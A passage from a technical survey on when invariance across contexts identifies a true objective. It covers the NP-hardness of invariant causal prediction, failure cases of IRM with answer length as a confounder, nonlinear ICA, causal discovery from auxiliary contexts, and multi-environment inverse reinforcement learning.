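*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* makes a more standard assumption, that P does not equal NP. Its NP-hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions, and meeting any one of them satisfies it. The proof converts any such formula into the covariances of two contexts, so that a non-trivial invariant set of features exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The covariances are exact, so collecting more data would not make the problem easier.

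The result also holds when the identification condition guarantees a unique best answer, although that version uses a randomised conversion. It holds even when every wrong rule changes by a large amount between the contexts. Larger differences between contexts can therefore reduce the data needed without removing the worst-case computing barrier. The same paper argues that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in all cases. In ordinary sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods can predict well even when they select some wrong features.

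### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Many hardness results used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. Neither of the two barriers to invariant prediction depends on the hypothesis, so both still hold.

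Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, the NP-hardness proof cannot show that the worst cases take exponential time, only that they take more than polynomial time if P does not equal NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm gives no comparable speed-up for NP problems in general, because converting them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The hardness proof also converts 3-SAT into invariant prediction, not the reverse, so a faster 3-SAT solver doesn't automatically find invariant features faster.

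The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A proof that P equals NP would remove the NP-hardness barrier altogether, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated that question as unsolved in late November.

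### Assumptions that make the search fast

The hardness results describe worst cases, and extra structure can make the search easy. For example, Causal Dantzig's assumption of additive changes reduces the search to solving linear equations. In the simplest of the other helpful structures that Zhou and colleagues list, the objective features' correlations with the rating stay the same across contexts, while each confounder's correlation changes. A developer can then compute the range of each feature's correlation across contexts and discard the features whose correlations vary. If the ranges for the two kinds of feature differ by Δ, the data needed per context grow as 1/Δ² but only logarithmically with the number of features. However, this test would also discard an objective feature whose correlation changed only because helpfulness varied more in one context than in another.

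*Fundamental Computational Limits* offers a method that lets the analyst choose how much computing to spend. It minimises the average squared error plus

λ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the weight on feature j, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and wⱼ is an upper bound on how much the predictions can vary between contexts when feature j is included. Calculating the wⱼ is the expensive step, and a setting k limits the work that goes into it. If the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a small k is enough to recover the true weights. Raising k to the total number of features gives the same guarantee as EILLS, under the same conditions, but the computing cost is again exponential.

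## Do the counts survive when relations are not linear?

The K + 1 threshold works because a linear learner has only one weight to set for each of K confounders, and each suitable context restricts those weights further until all of them must be zero. A neural network can treat the same confounder differently over different ranges, so its use of the confounders has no fixed number of degrees of freedom for the contexts to remove.

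Suppose length is the only confounder, and answers are short, medium or long in these proportions:

| Answers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A, approved | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Context A, disapproved | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Context B, approved | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Context B, disapproved | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Approved answers are longer than disapproved ones in context A and shorter in context B. No single weight on length suits both, so two contexts are enough for a linear learner to rule length out. But a flexible learner can use the feature "medium length". If approval and disapproval are equally common, raters approve 67% of medium answers and 36% of the others in both contexts. The feature is invariant across these two contexts and improves accuracy, but its relation to approval may not hold in a third.

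A third context may eliminate this feature, but with finer categories the learner can look for another set of lengths that works in all three. Each context adds two conditions, one for approved answers and one for disapproved answers, while a continuous scale has infinitely many points to include or leave out. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the confounders are normally distributed given the rating, for any finite number of contexts there is some informative set that passes the test. The exceptions are when the confounders have no link to the rating in one of the contexts, or when two contexts are exact mirror images. In both cases, a feature built only from confounders can be invariant only if it is uninformative.

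### A rule that looks invariant in training

Even those exceptions offer little protection if a developer can check invariance only approximately. Rosenfeld and colleagues let any invertible function mix the features, and study the practical version of IRM. This version replaces the requirement of exact invariance with a penalty based on how strongly each context's data would change the weights.

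They then construct a rule with the same weights that ordinary training produces, including those on the confounders, but with altered features. For each training context, they place one ball around the average confounder values of approved answers and another around those of disapproved answers. If an answer's confounders lie inside any ball, the rule replaces them with zeros. Otherwise, it uses them unchanged.

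In high dimensions, almost every answer lies about √K standard deviations from its average, so balls of radius √(εK), with ε a little above 1, contain nearly all of them. The share of training answers outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−K · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With ε = 2, this bound is 54% for five confounders, 0.2% for 50, and about one in 70 billion for 200. The penalty shrinks in proportion to p², apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The rule is therefore almost indistinguishable from the best objective-only rule on the training data, and telling them apart would take exponentially many samples.

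In a new context far from all the balls, the rule uses the confounders on nearly every answer. If the confounders' correlations with the rating are reversed strongly enough, the rule is wrong on more than 97.5% − q of answers, where q bounds the share that still fall inside a ball. This also assumes that the ordinary rule's weights on the confounders predict reasonably well in each training context. With ten training contexts, 200 confounders and ε = 2, q is below 0.1% if the new averages are at least 24 standard deviations from the centre of every ball. The published formula gives about 61 standard deviations, because the proof overestimates how widely answers scatter in any one direction.

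An exact reversal of one training context would be harmless, because approved answers would land in the ball around the disapproved ones. The rule fails on unfamiliar reversals, such as one three times as strong as anything in training.

To exclude rules of this kind, the training contexts must roughly cover the space of confounder values that might occur in deployment. With K confounders, covering a region with balls half as wide takes at least 2^K balls. Each context supplies two balls, so at least 2^(K−1) contexts are needed, which is 16 for five confounders and more than 500,000 for 20. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with such coverage, ordinary training should do just as well.

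However, the theorem shows only that such a rule exists, not that training finds it. To find it, a network would have to learn a sharp boundary where it has almost no data. The rule is also not exactly invariant, so an exact test with unlimited data would reject it.

### A weaker test lets length through

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that occurs with only two yes-or-no features. We can read one as whether an answer passes a helpfulness check and the other as whether it is long. Half the ratings are +1 and half are −1. The check agrees with the rating 90% of the time in every context, while length agrees with it 80% of the time in context A and 75% in context B.

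Full invariance requires answers with the same score to have the same average rating in every context. Only two rules satisfy this: one that uses the check alone, and one that gives every answer a score of zero. The practical form of IRM tests only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would reduce the error in some context. For squared error, a rule f passes if

E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)] = 0 in every context.

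The table shows the scores for answers that pass the check. The scores for answers that fail are mirror images of these. The loss is half the mean squared error. In the reversed context, length agrees with the rating only 10% of the time.

| Method | Score if long | Score if short | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
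| Full invariance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical form relies on length even more than ordinary training does. Among answers that pass the check, it scores long ones slightly too high and short ones slightly too low, and these errors cancel in the test.

Adding more contexts does not solve the problem. Both E[f(X)²] and E[f(X)·Y] change linearly with how often length agrees with the rating, so a rule that passes in two different contexts passes in every context. Kamath and colleagues found that the practical form yields the same rule however many contexts we add, as long as length agrees with the rating more than 72% of the time in each.

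All three rules give positive scores to the same answers, so counting errors would not distinguish them. But the size of a score matters in a reward model. The practical form scores a long answer that passes the check 0.66 higher than a short one that also passes, so training for high reward would favour length.

The failure was milder in trained networks. On coloured digits with the same correlations, IRM did about as well as ordinary training in the reversed context. With Arjovsky and colleagues' original correlations, where colour predicted the label better than the digit did, IRM clearly outperformed ordinary training.

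### Structure that makes a few contexts enough

Kamath and colleagues also ask when a few contexts can represent a larger family, where each context corresponds to a setting θ. If the probabilities are only known to change continuously with θ, even infinitely many training contexts can be too few, because the pattern may change outside the range they cover. If the probabilities are *analytic* functions of θ, their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two contexts then determine the fully invariant rules for the whole family, provided the features and ratings take finitely many values. For continuous features, their theorem requires a continuous range of training contexts, which fits the earlier argument about sets of lengths.

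Separate feature columns also help here. Patel compares the whole distribution of ratings given each set of features, so the earlier result about the smallest invariant set holds whatever form the relations take. The result requires this distribution to change between contexts for every set that contains a consequence of the rating or omits a cause. For sets that contain a consequence, it is enough that some context alters a link between the rating and each consequence. For sets that omit a cause, the contexts usually have to shift each cause relative to the others. A single new context can do all of this, so two contexts may still be enough.

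Nonlinear relations make these conditions easier to violate. If ratings have a ceiling, a context that raises helpfulness can push answers so close to that ceiling that other causes no longer affect the ratings. The contexts must also overlap, since a context with no long answers provides no information about how raters there would treat them. Testing is also harder. Two natural tests with a nominal false rejection rate of 5% wrongly rejected an invariant set 49% and 100% of the time.

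### Recovering every hidden factor

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (nonlinear ICA) is a method for recovering all the hidden factors behind mixed features, using the factors' statistical independence. One context is not enough. For example, if two factors have the same normal distribution, rotating them gives two other independent factors that can explain the data equally well.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an observed "auxiliary variable", which can be the context. The data are x = f(s), where f is any smooth, invertible function of n hidden factors. Within each context e the factors are independent, and factor i has log-density qᵢ(sᵢ, e). Now list the slopes and curvatures of these log-densities:

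w(s, e) = (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″).

The *assumption of variability* requires that, at every point s, there are 2n + 1 contexts for which the 2n differences w(s, eⱼ) − w(s, e₀) are linearly independent. With unlimited data, the method then recovers each factor up to an invertible transformation of its scale, though it does not label the factors.

The proof uses subtraction, as the linear ones do. Suppose we propose other factors y that are also independent in every context, and write each true factor as a function vᵢ(y). Because the proposed factors are independent, no term in their log-density involves two of them together. Differentiating with respect to two proposed factors, yⱼ and yₖ, therefore gives

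Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c,

where c is the same in every context. Subtracting one context from the others cancels c and leaves 2n equations. The unknowns are the n products of derivatives and the n second derivatives. If the equations are independent, all the unknowns are zero, so each true factor depends on only one proposed factor.

This takes 21 contexts for five objective and five confounder dimensions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) also requires 21 for ten normal factors whose means and variances both change. Its general count is nk + 1, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters that describe each factor's distribution. The matrix of parameter differences must also be invertible. If only the means of normal factors change, no number of contexts can separate the factors, because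 rotated versions fit equally well.

In a simulation with five factors, 40 contexts and 1,000 observations per context, the estimates of Khemakhem and colleagues had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while three comparison methods failed to recover the factors. The researchers originally extended their theorem to discrete observations, which would include text, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither theorem establishes how much data is needed.

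### Two auxiliary contexts for causal models

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) need only three contexts, one base and two auxiliary, for any number of variables. In their model, each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own noise. The causal links contain no loops (*acyclic*), and the map from noise to variables is smooth and *bijective* (invertible).

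The noise terms must be independent of one another, and the distribution of each must change in both auxiliary contexts. They can have any smooth distribution with positive density. An earlier two-context theorem, from *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025), required normal noise and contexts that only rescale it. The newer theorem still assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

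Suppose helpfulness is S₁ and length is helpfulness plus S₂, where both noise terms are normal with mean zero and variance 1 in the base context. Their variances are 1/2 and 1/3 in auxiliary context A, and 1/3 and 1/2 in auxiliary context B. For each variable, take the slope of the joint log-density in the base context and subtract the slope in an auxiliary context:

| Variable | Difference from A | Difference from B | Ratio |
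|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | S₁ − 2S₂ | 2S₁ − S₂ | Varies between answers |
| Length | 2S₂ | S₂ | 2 |

The ratio for length is always 2, so it is independent of helpfulness. The ratio for helpfulness depends on both noise terms and is related to length. This shows that helpfulness affects length, not the reverse.

The same steps work for nonlinear relations. Subtraction cancels a term introduced by the change of variables from noise to observations, and division cancels the slope of the unknown function that produces length. The proof therefore uses two auxiliary contexts. In general, the ratio for a variable is independent of all the other variables exactly when that variable affects none of them. The method finds such a variable, removes it and repeats until all the variables are in causal order. This order determines the causal graph and, up to an invertible transformation, each noise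 term.

The auxiliary contexts must also change the noise terms in different proportions. If both variances were 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B, the ratio for helpfulness would always be 1/2, and the order would remain unknown.

In Montagna and Locatello's simulations with 3,000 observations per context, the estimated order ruled out about 10% of causal links with three variables and 30% with 20. Methods designed for a single context did no better than a random order.

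### Why the counts differ

| Result | How features reach the learner | What must change | Contexts for five and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear | Linear mixture | Confounder means, in K independent directions | 6 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, nonlinear | Any invertible mixture | Confounders must roughly cover the space | No fixed number |
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible mixture | All factors, in 2n independent ways | 21 |
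| Montagna and Locatello | One column per causal variable | All noise terms, in different proportions | 3 |

The positive results are consistent with the nonlinear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. IRM checks only how well features predict the rating, so it may discard any other information. Nonlinear ICA models all the observed data and requires an invertible representation. The rule with the balls isn't invertible because it sets many different confounder values to zero, so nonlinear ICA would exclude it.

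But nonlinear ICA also requires the objective to vary. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the objective features have the same distribution in every context for a given rating. They also correlate with the confounders within each context, because both are related to the rating. Treating every combination of context and rating as a separate value of the auxiliary variable removes this correlation. The distribution of the objective features then changes only between approved and disapproved answers, always in the same direction, so five objective features cannot provide the independent changes the theorem requires.

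The number of contexts needed drops from 21 to three because Montagna and Locatello assume a causal order, in which each variable depends only on its own noise and the noise of variables earlier in the order. If helpfulness and length are independent but we observe only their sum and difference, both measurements depend on both noise terms, so no such order exists and the theorem does not apply. They note that without a causal order, the number of contexts has to grow with the number of variables.

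Using their theorem to find what causes a rating adds another difficulty. The rating is then one of the variables, so its noise must change between contexts, whereas Peters and colleagues assume that this noise stays the same. A developer would therefore need raters whose consistency varies between contexts but who all respond to helpfulness and length in the same way.

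## When does behaviour in several environments reveal the reward behind it?

The data so far have mostly been ratings or comparisons, but sometimes a developer has only a record of what someone did, such as a driver's manoeuvres or a writer's edits. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from such a record by assuming that the person, usually called the *expert*, was pursuing that reward over many steps. If the same reward guides an expert in several environments, that reward is the shared objective and each environment is a context.

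The main confounder here is the environment. People often choose an action for what it leads to, so their behaviour depends on the reward, the *dynamics* (how actions change the situation) and how far ahead they plan. An editor may lengthen a draft because long drafts are rewarding, or because a long draft is easier to improve later.

### What one environment leaves open

The usual model is a *Markov decision process* with finite sets of states and actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). A reward t steps away counts δᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* δ is at least 0 and less than 1. An expert with δ = 0 considers only the immediate reward.

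Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which is τ times the entropy (randomness) of the choices. Such an expert takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((q(s, a) − v(s))/τ), where q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The *value function* v(s) is the best total the expert can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus, and q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With two actions and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with long-run value in place of reward. Solving for the reward gives

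r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − δ Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π and T, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any v, this formula gives a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S|·|A| numbers. The behaviour supplies only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves |S| free numbers, one per state.

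Suppose an editor's draft is either short or long, and at each step the editor keeps its length or changes it. Let τ be 1. The table shows three possible rewards and how often each would lead a patient editor (δ = 0.5) and a myopic one (δ = 0) to choose the action that leaves the draft short.

| Reward | Keep short | Lengthen | Keep long | Shorten | Patient editor chooses short | Myopic editor chooses short |
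|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| Pro-short | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 73% | 50% |

The mixed reward adds two points if the draft is long at the start of a step and subtracts one if it is long at the end. For a patient editor these cancel exactly, because leaving the draft long loses one point now and gains two at the next step, where points count half as much. The patient editor therefore behaves as if length did not matter, and more observation in this environment cannot distinguish the mixed reward from the indifferent one.

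Cao and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They searched for a reward that reproduced the expert's exact choice probabilities, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. They also note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the expert is myopic, meaning that it considers only immediate reward. This assumption gives a single reward, but if the expert was planning ahead, that reward wrongly includes the value of future states.

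### The two-environment condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for whether two environments are enough. Two experts share a reward but face different dynamics, T₁ and T₂, or have different discount factors, δ₁ and δ₂. Each expert's behaviour gives an expression for the same reward, so the two expressions must be equal:

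τ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − δ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a)·v₁(s′) = τ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − δ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a)·v₂(s′).

Only v₁ and v₂ are unknown. If we write them as columns, and write T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action a, this becomes

(I − δ₁T₁ₐ)v₁ − (I − δ₂T₂ₐ)v₂ = τ(log π₂(a|·) − log π₁(a|·)).

Each action gives |S| such equations, so all the actions together give |A|·|S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Their coefficient matrix M depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors.

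M can never have rank 2|S|, because adding a constant c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − δ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − δ₂) without changing anyone's behaviour. The highest possible rank is therefore 2|S| − 1. If M reaches it, this shift is the only remaining freedom, so we can solve for v₁ and obtain the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some other change to the value functions also fits both experts, and Rolland and colleagues show that it alters the reward by more than a constant. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant if and only if

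rank M = 2|S| − 1.

This condition is equivalent to an earlier one from Cao and colleagues, who call such a pair of environments "value-distinguishing", but it is easier to check. Each additional expert adds its own equations and |S| unknowns, and the required rank for n experts is n|S| − 1.

Suppose we observe a patient editor and a myopic one, and let u and w be changes to their value functions that leave both editors' behaviour the same. The four combinations of state and action then require:

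| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keep short | 0.5·u(short) = w(short) |
| Lengthen | u(short) − 0.5·u(long) = w(short) |
| Keep long | 0.5·u(long) = w(long) |
| Shorten | u(long) − 0.5·u(short) = w(long) |

The first two requirements imply that u(short) = u(long), and so do the last two. Only three of the four equations are therefore independent, so the rank is 3, which is 2·2 − 1. This means the behaviour of the two editors together determines the reward up to a constant. If the patient editor chooses short half the time and the myopic one chooses it 73% of the time, only the mixed reward fits.

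In the additive model, no number of contexts is enough because the local part can be any function. Here the local part must have the form v − δTv, with δ and T known, so each new context adds only |S| unknowns while supplying |S|·(|A| − 1) new numbers about behaviour. With at least two actions and any number of states, two contexts therefore supply at least as many numbers as the reward has. Some of these numbers can still be redundant, as when two identical environments give a rank of only |S|.

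### Different horizons in the same environment

The two editors worked in the same environment and differed only in their discount factors. In this special case, the ambiguous changes u and w must satisfy

u − w = Tₐ(δ₁u − δ₂w) for every action a.

The left side is the same for every action, so subtracting the equation for action b leaves (Tₐ − T_b)(δ₁u − δ₂w) = 0. Rolland and colleagues stack the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and require the result to have rank |S| − 1, which means the actions must lead to sufficiently different next states. If the condition holds, δ₁u − δ₂w must be constant across states. Then u − w is constant too, so u and w are both constant and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. When Cao and colleagues added a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25 to their ten-state simulation, they consistently recovered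 the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

The same rank condition makes one expert sufficient if the reward depends only on the state. Two actions taken in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues point out that many behaviours cannot be explained by a state-only reward, so if the assumption is false, the equations will often have no solution. But a false assumption can also go unnoticed, because the patient editor with the mixed reward behaves exactly like an indifferent one, and a constant reward, which is state-only, would explain that behaviour.

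A deadline can help for a similar reason. The expert plans far ahead when many steps remain, but on the last step only the immediate reward and the known final payoff matter, so a single environment can provide several planning horizons. To identify the reward this way, Cao and colleagues require that the reward stay the same over time, that the expert be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions divide the expert's time between the states in enough independent ways.

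### Tests in simulated environments

Rolland and colleagues applied their condition to four kinds of simulated environment.

| Environment | States | Difference between contexts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics | 18 | Transition probabilities | Rank 35, as required, in all 100 trials |
| Grid | 100 | Share of random moves, 0.4 and 0.2 | Condition holds |
| Windy grid | 400 | Distribution of wind directions | Reward not identifiable with any number of experts |
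| Investment by a firm | 400 | Size of productivity shocks, 0.02 and 0.04 | Rank 552, but 799 required |

On the plain grid, an expert moves up, down, left or right, but some moves go to a random neighbouring square instead. Changing how often this happens was enough to identify the reward, and so was keeping it fixed and changing the discount factor. The recovered reward included a separate penalty for each direction of movement. These simulations used exact choice probabilities and dynamics, so they confirm the algebra without showing how much data a real application would need. (With estimated dynamics, even the rank is uncertain.)

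In the investment model, a firm decides how much to invest given its capital and current productivity. The matrix has 800 columns and a rank of 552, so 248 numbers remain free. Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. This adds three unknown weights and many more equations. The enlarged matrix has full rank, 803, so the data determine all three weights (1, 1 and −1). The data also determine the constant, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every situation.

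The restriction works because it excludes nearly all the rewards consistent with the behaviour. It also assumes the list of features is complete. If a developer assumed an editor's reward depended only on helpfulness and length, any reward for a confident tone would either distort those two weights or leave the equations without a solution.

### Things the expert cannot influence

Wind direction in the windy grid and productivity in the investment model are *exogenous variables*, meaning that their next value depends only on their present value and not on the expert's actions or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

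Suppose the editor's drafts are about easy or hard topics, and the editor's actions don't affect which topic comes next. Adding five points to every reward on hard topics then changes none of the editor's decisions. It raises the editor's value function by an amount that depends only on the topic. We can calculate a matching increase for every other expert, whatever their discount factor and however often their topics change, so observing experts in more of these environments does not reveal whether the reward includes the extra five points.

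An exogenous variable with m possible values leaves at least m free numbers instead of one. Productivity takes 20 values in the investment model, which accounts for only 20 of the 248 free numbers. The other 228 probably remain because the two contexts differ in little else.

These extra constants don't affect behaviour as long as the agent can't influence the variable. But if a new environment lets an agent choose its topics, an agent trained on the reward with the extra five points may seek out hard topics. An agent trained on the original reward would not, although both rewards fit the training data equally well.

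### Good behaviour without knowing the reward

A developer may only need a reward that produces the right behaviour in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this too. Let M₁₂ be the matrix for two observed experts, and M₁₂₃ the matrix after adding a third expert in the new environment. Every reward compatible with the first two experts leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if

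rank M₁₂₃ − rank M₁₂ = |S|.

The third expert adds |S| unknowns, the values of v₃. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the extra equations only determine v₃ from the other value functions. Watching an expert in the new environment would then add no information about the reward, so the remaining ambiguity can't affect behaviour there. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two experts perfectly leads to worse behaviour in the new environment.

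On the windy grid, four experts with different wind distributions were enough for this condition to hold under a new distribution. Adding more experts did not reduce the ambiguity in the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent that Rolland and colleagues trained on it behaved optimally under the new winds. They conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions. In the investment model, two experts were enough to predict behaviour under productivity shocks of size 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two training values.

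Predicting behaviour can be easier under a new discount factor than under new dynamics. Two experts with different discount factors are enough to predict behaviour at any third discount factor if the order of any two actions does not change their combined effect, as with "up" and "right" on a grid without edges. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions where order does matter and the prediction can fail. The condition is not necessary, though, since the prediction still worked on their windy grid, where the edges make the order of some actions matter.

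### When the discount factors are unknown

All of these results assume that the observer knows how far ahead each expert plans. Without that knowledge, two contexts that pass the rank test can still give the wrong reward. Suppose editor A chooses short half the time and editor B does so 73% of the time. These choices imply the mixed reward if A is the patient editor, but they fit the pro-short reward exactly if B is. M has full rank under both pairs of discount factors, so the rank test can't show which reward is right.

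The mistake matters when we use the reward elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, an editor with the mixed reward would choose long 69% of the time, while one with the pro-short reward would choose it 14% of the time.

In this small example, the two editors' behaviour supplies four numbers. Estimating the reward uses three of them, not counting the constant, leaving one for two unknown discount factors. In a richer environment with 18 states and five actions, two experts' behaviour supplies 144 numbers, and the reward uses 89. The remaining 55 may be enough to estimate the discount factors as well, but neither Cao and colleagues nor Rolland and colleagues prove that they are.

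### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn much more from each one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest route to a square x. A square y on the way may also be rewarding, but the observer can't tell from this maze. Moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close shows whether the agent would settle for y, and at what distance. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental* because more experiments can remove it. They call the choice of the reward's units and zero point *representational* because it doesn't affect behaviour in any environment.

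They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert always takes the best action, with no bonus for varying its actions. Their first procedure changes only the dynamics. It starts by pairing up the states and letting the expert choose between the two in each pair, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. It finds the worst state in the same way.

In each remaining state, the procedure then offers the expert a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the expert is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. The observer adjusts α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values with each adjustment. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε).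 With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

Few observers can set the dynamics so freely. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, assuming the least informative response. With more environments by a logarithmic factor, this greedy method rules out nearly the same volume of rewards as the best strategy. They tested mazes with 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. The best reward estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on some square.

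Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known reward for each task. A person maximises θ + R, where R is the goal of the current task, such as parking a car, and θ covers concerns that apply to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The observer knows R and wants to learn θ. (If R were unknown, the ambiguity of the additive model would return.)

If the observer can also choose the task reward R, each demonstration can halve the uncertainty about θ in every state at once. In each state the person can stay or move to a reference state with zero reward, and staying shows that θ + R is at least zero there. The observer then adjusts R in all the states before the next demonstration. If θ starts between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations reduce the error to about 0.001, regardless of the number of states. The known task rewards also fix the units of θ,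 so it is identifiable up to a constant.

When someone else chooses the tasks, identification is generally impossible, since the same task may come up every time. Amin and colleagues therefore count surprises, which are tasks where the agent's behaviour falls short of the best by more than ε. The person gives a demonstration only after a surprise. The agent encloses all the values of θ that are still possible in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and acts as if its centre were correct. Each demonstration shows which side of a plane through the centre contains θ, so the agent discards the other side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

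For a θ made up of d numbers, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of surprises under any method grows at least as d·log(1/ε). The upper bound holds for any sequence of tasks, but the agent may never learn θ, just as the agent on the windy grid did well without the true reward.

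In an intermediate case, the observer can choose the task rewards but not the dynamics. Each way of behaving produces a list of the average time spent in each state. If some weighted sum of these times is the same for every possible behaviour, the part of θ along those weights never affects a choice. Amin and colleagues measure how much the lists vary in the direction where they vary least. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to this variation, so a tenth of the variation allows ten times the error.

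### Teaching across environments

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues ask how a teacher who knows the reward should convey it to a learner. The reward is a weighted sum of features. The teacher can give demonstrations or comparisons, correct the learner's behaviour, or stop it partway. Each piece of feedback implies that one course of action has at least as high a reward as another.

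Their first theorem shows why one environment may not be enough, even with unlimited feedback. Suppose the amount of some combination of features is the same for every course of action in the first environment but varies in the second. Adding any multiple of that combination to the reward then changes no judgement in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses a judgement in the second. The diagonal example, where length always equals helpfulness, is one such case.

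Larian and colleagues' method first lists every constraint on the reward that the training environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, and then picks pieces of feedback in the same way. They compared this with choosing the same amount of feedback at random. For each of two kinds of grid, one of them with lava to avoid, they generated 50 environments and held out ten for testing. The reward learned with their method led to perfect behaviour in the held-out plain grids and nearly perfect behaviour in the held-out lava grids, while random selection did worse on both.

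When teaching by demonstration, the method used fewer environments than random selection, with an average of 4.3 plain grids and 5.5 lava grids compared with 5.2 and 7.1. The improvement therefore came from which environments and feedback it chose.

With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down more, because they can also rank two poor courses of action, or two that start in different places.

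However, the teacher needs to know the correct reward and the dynamics of every training environment, so developers can't use the method directly to discover what helpfulness is. It would be more useful for passing on a reward that someone can already apply reliably but can't write down, though someone would still have to work out which constraints matter.

### How much depends on an ideal expert

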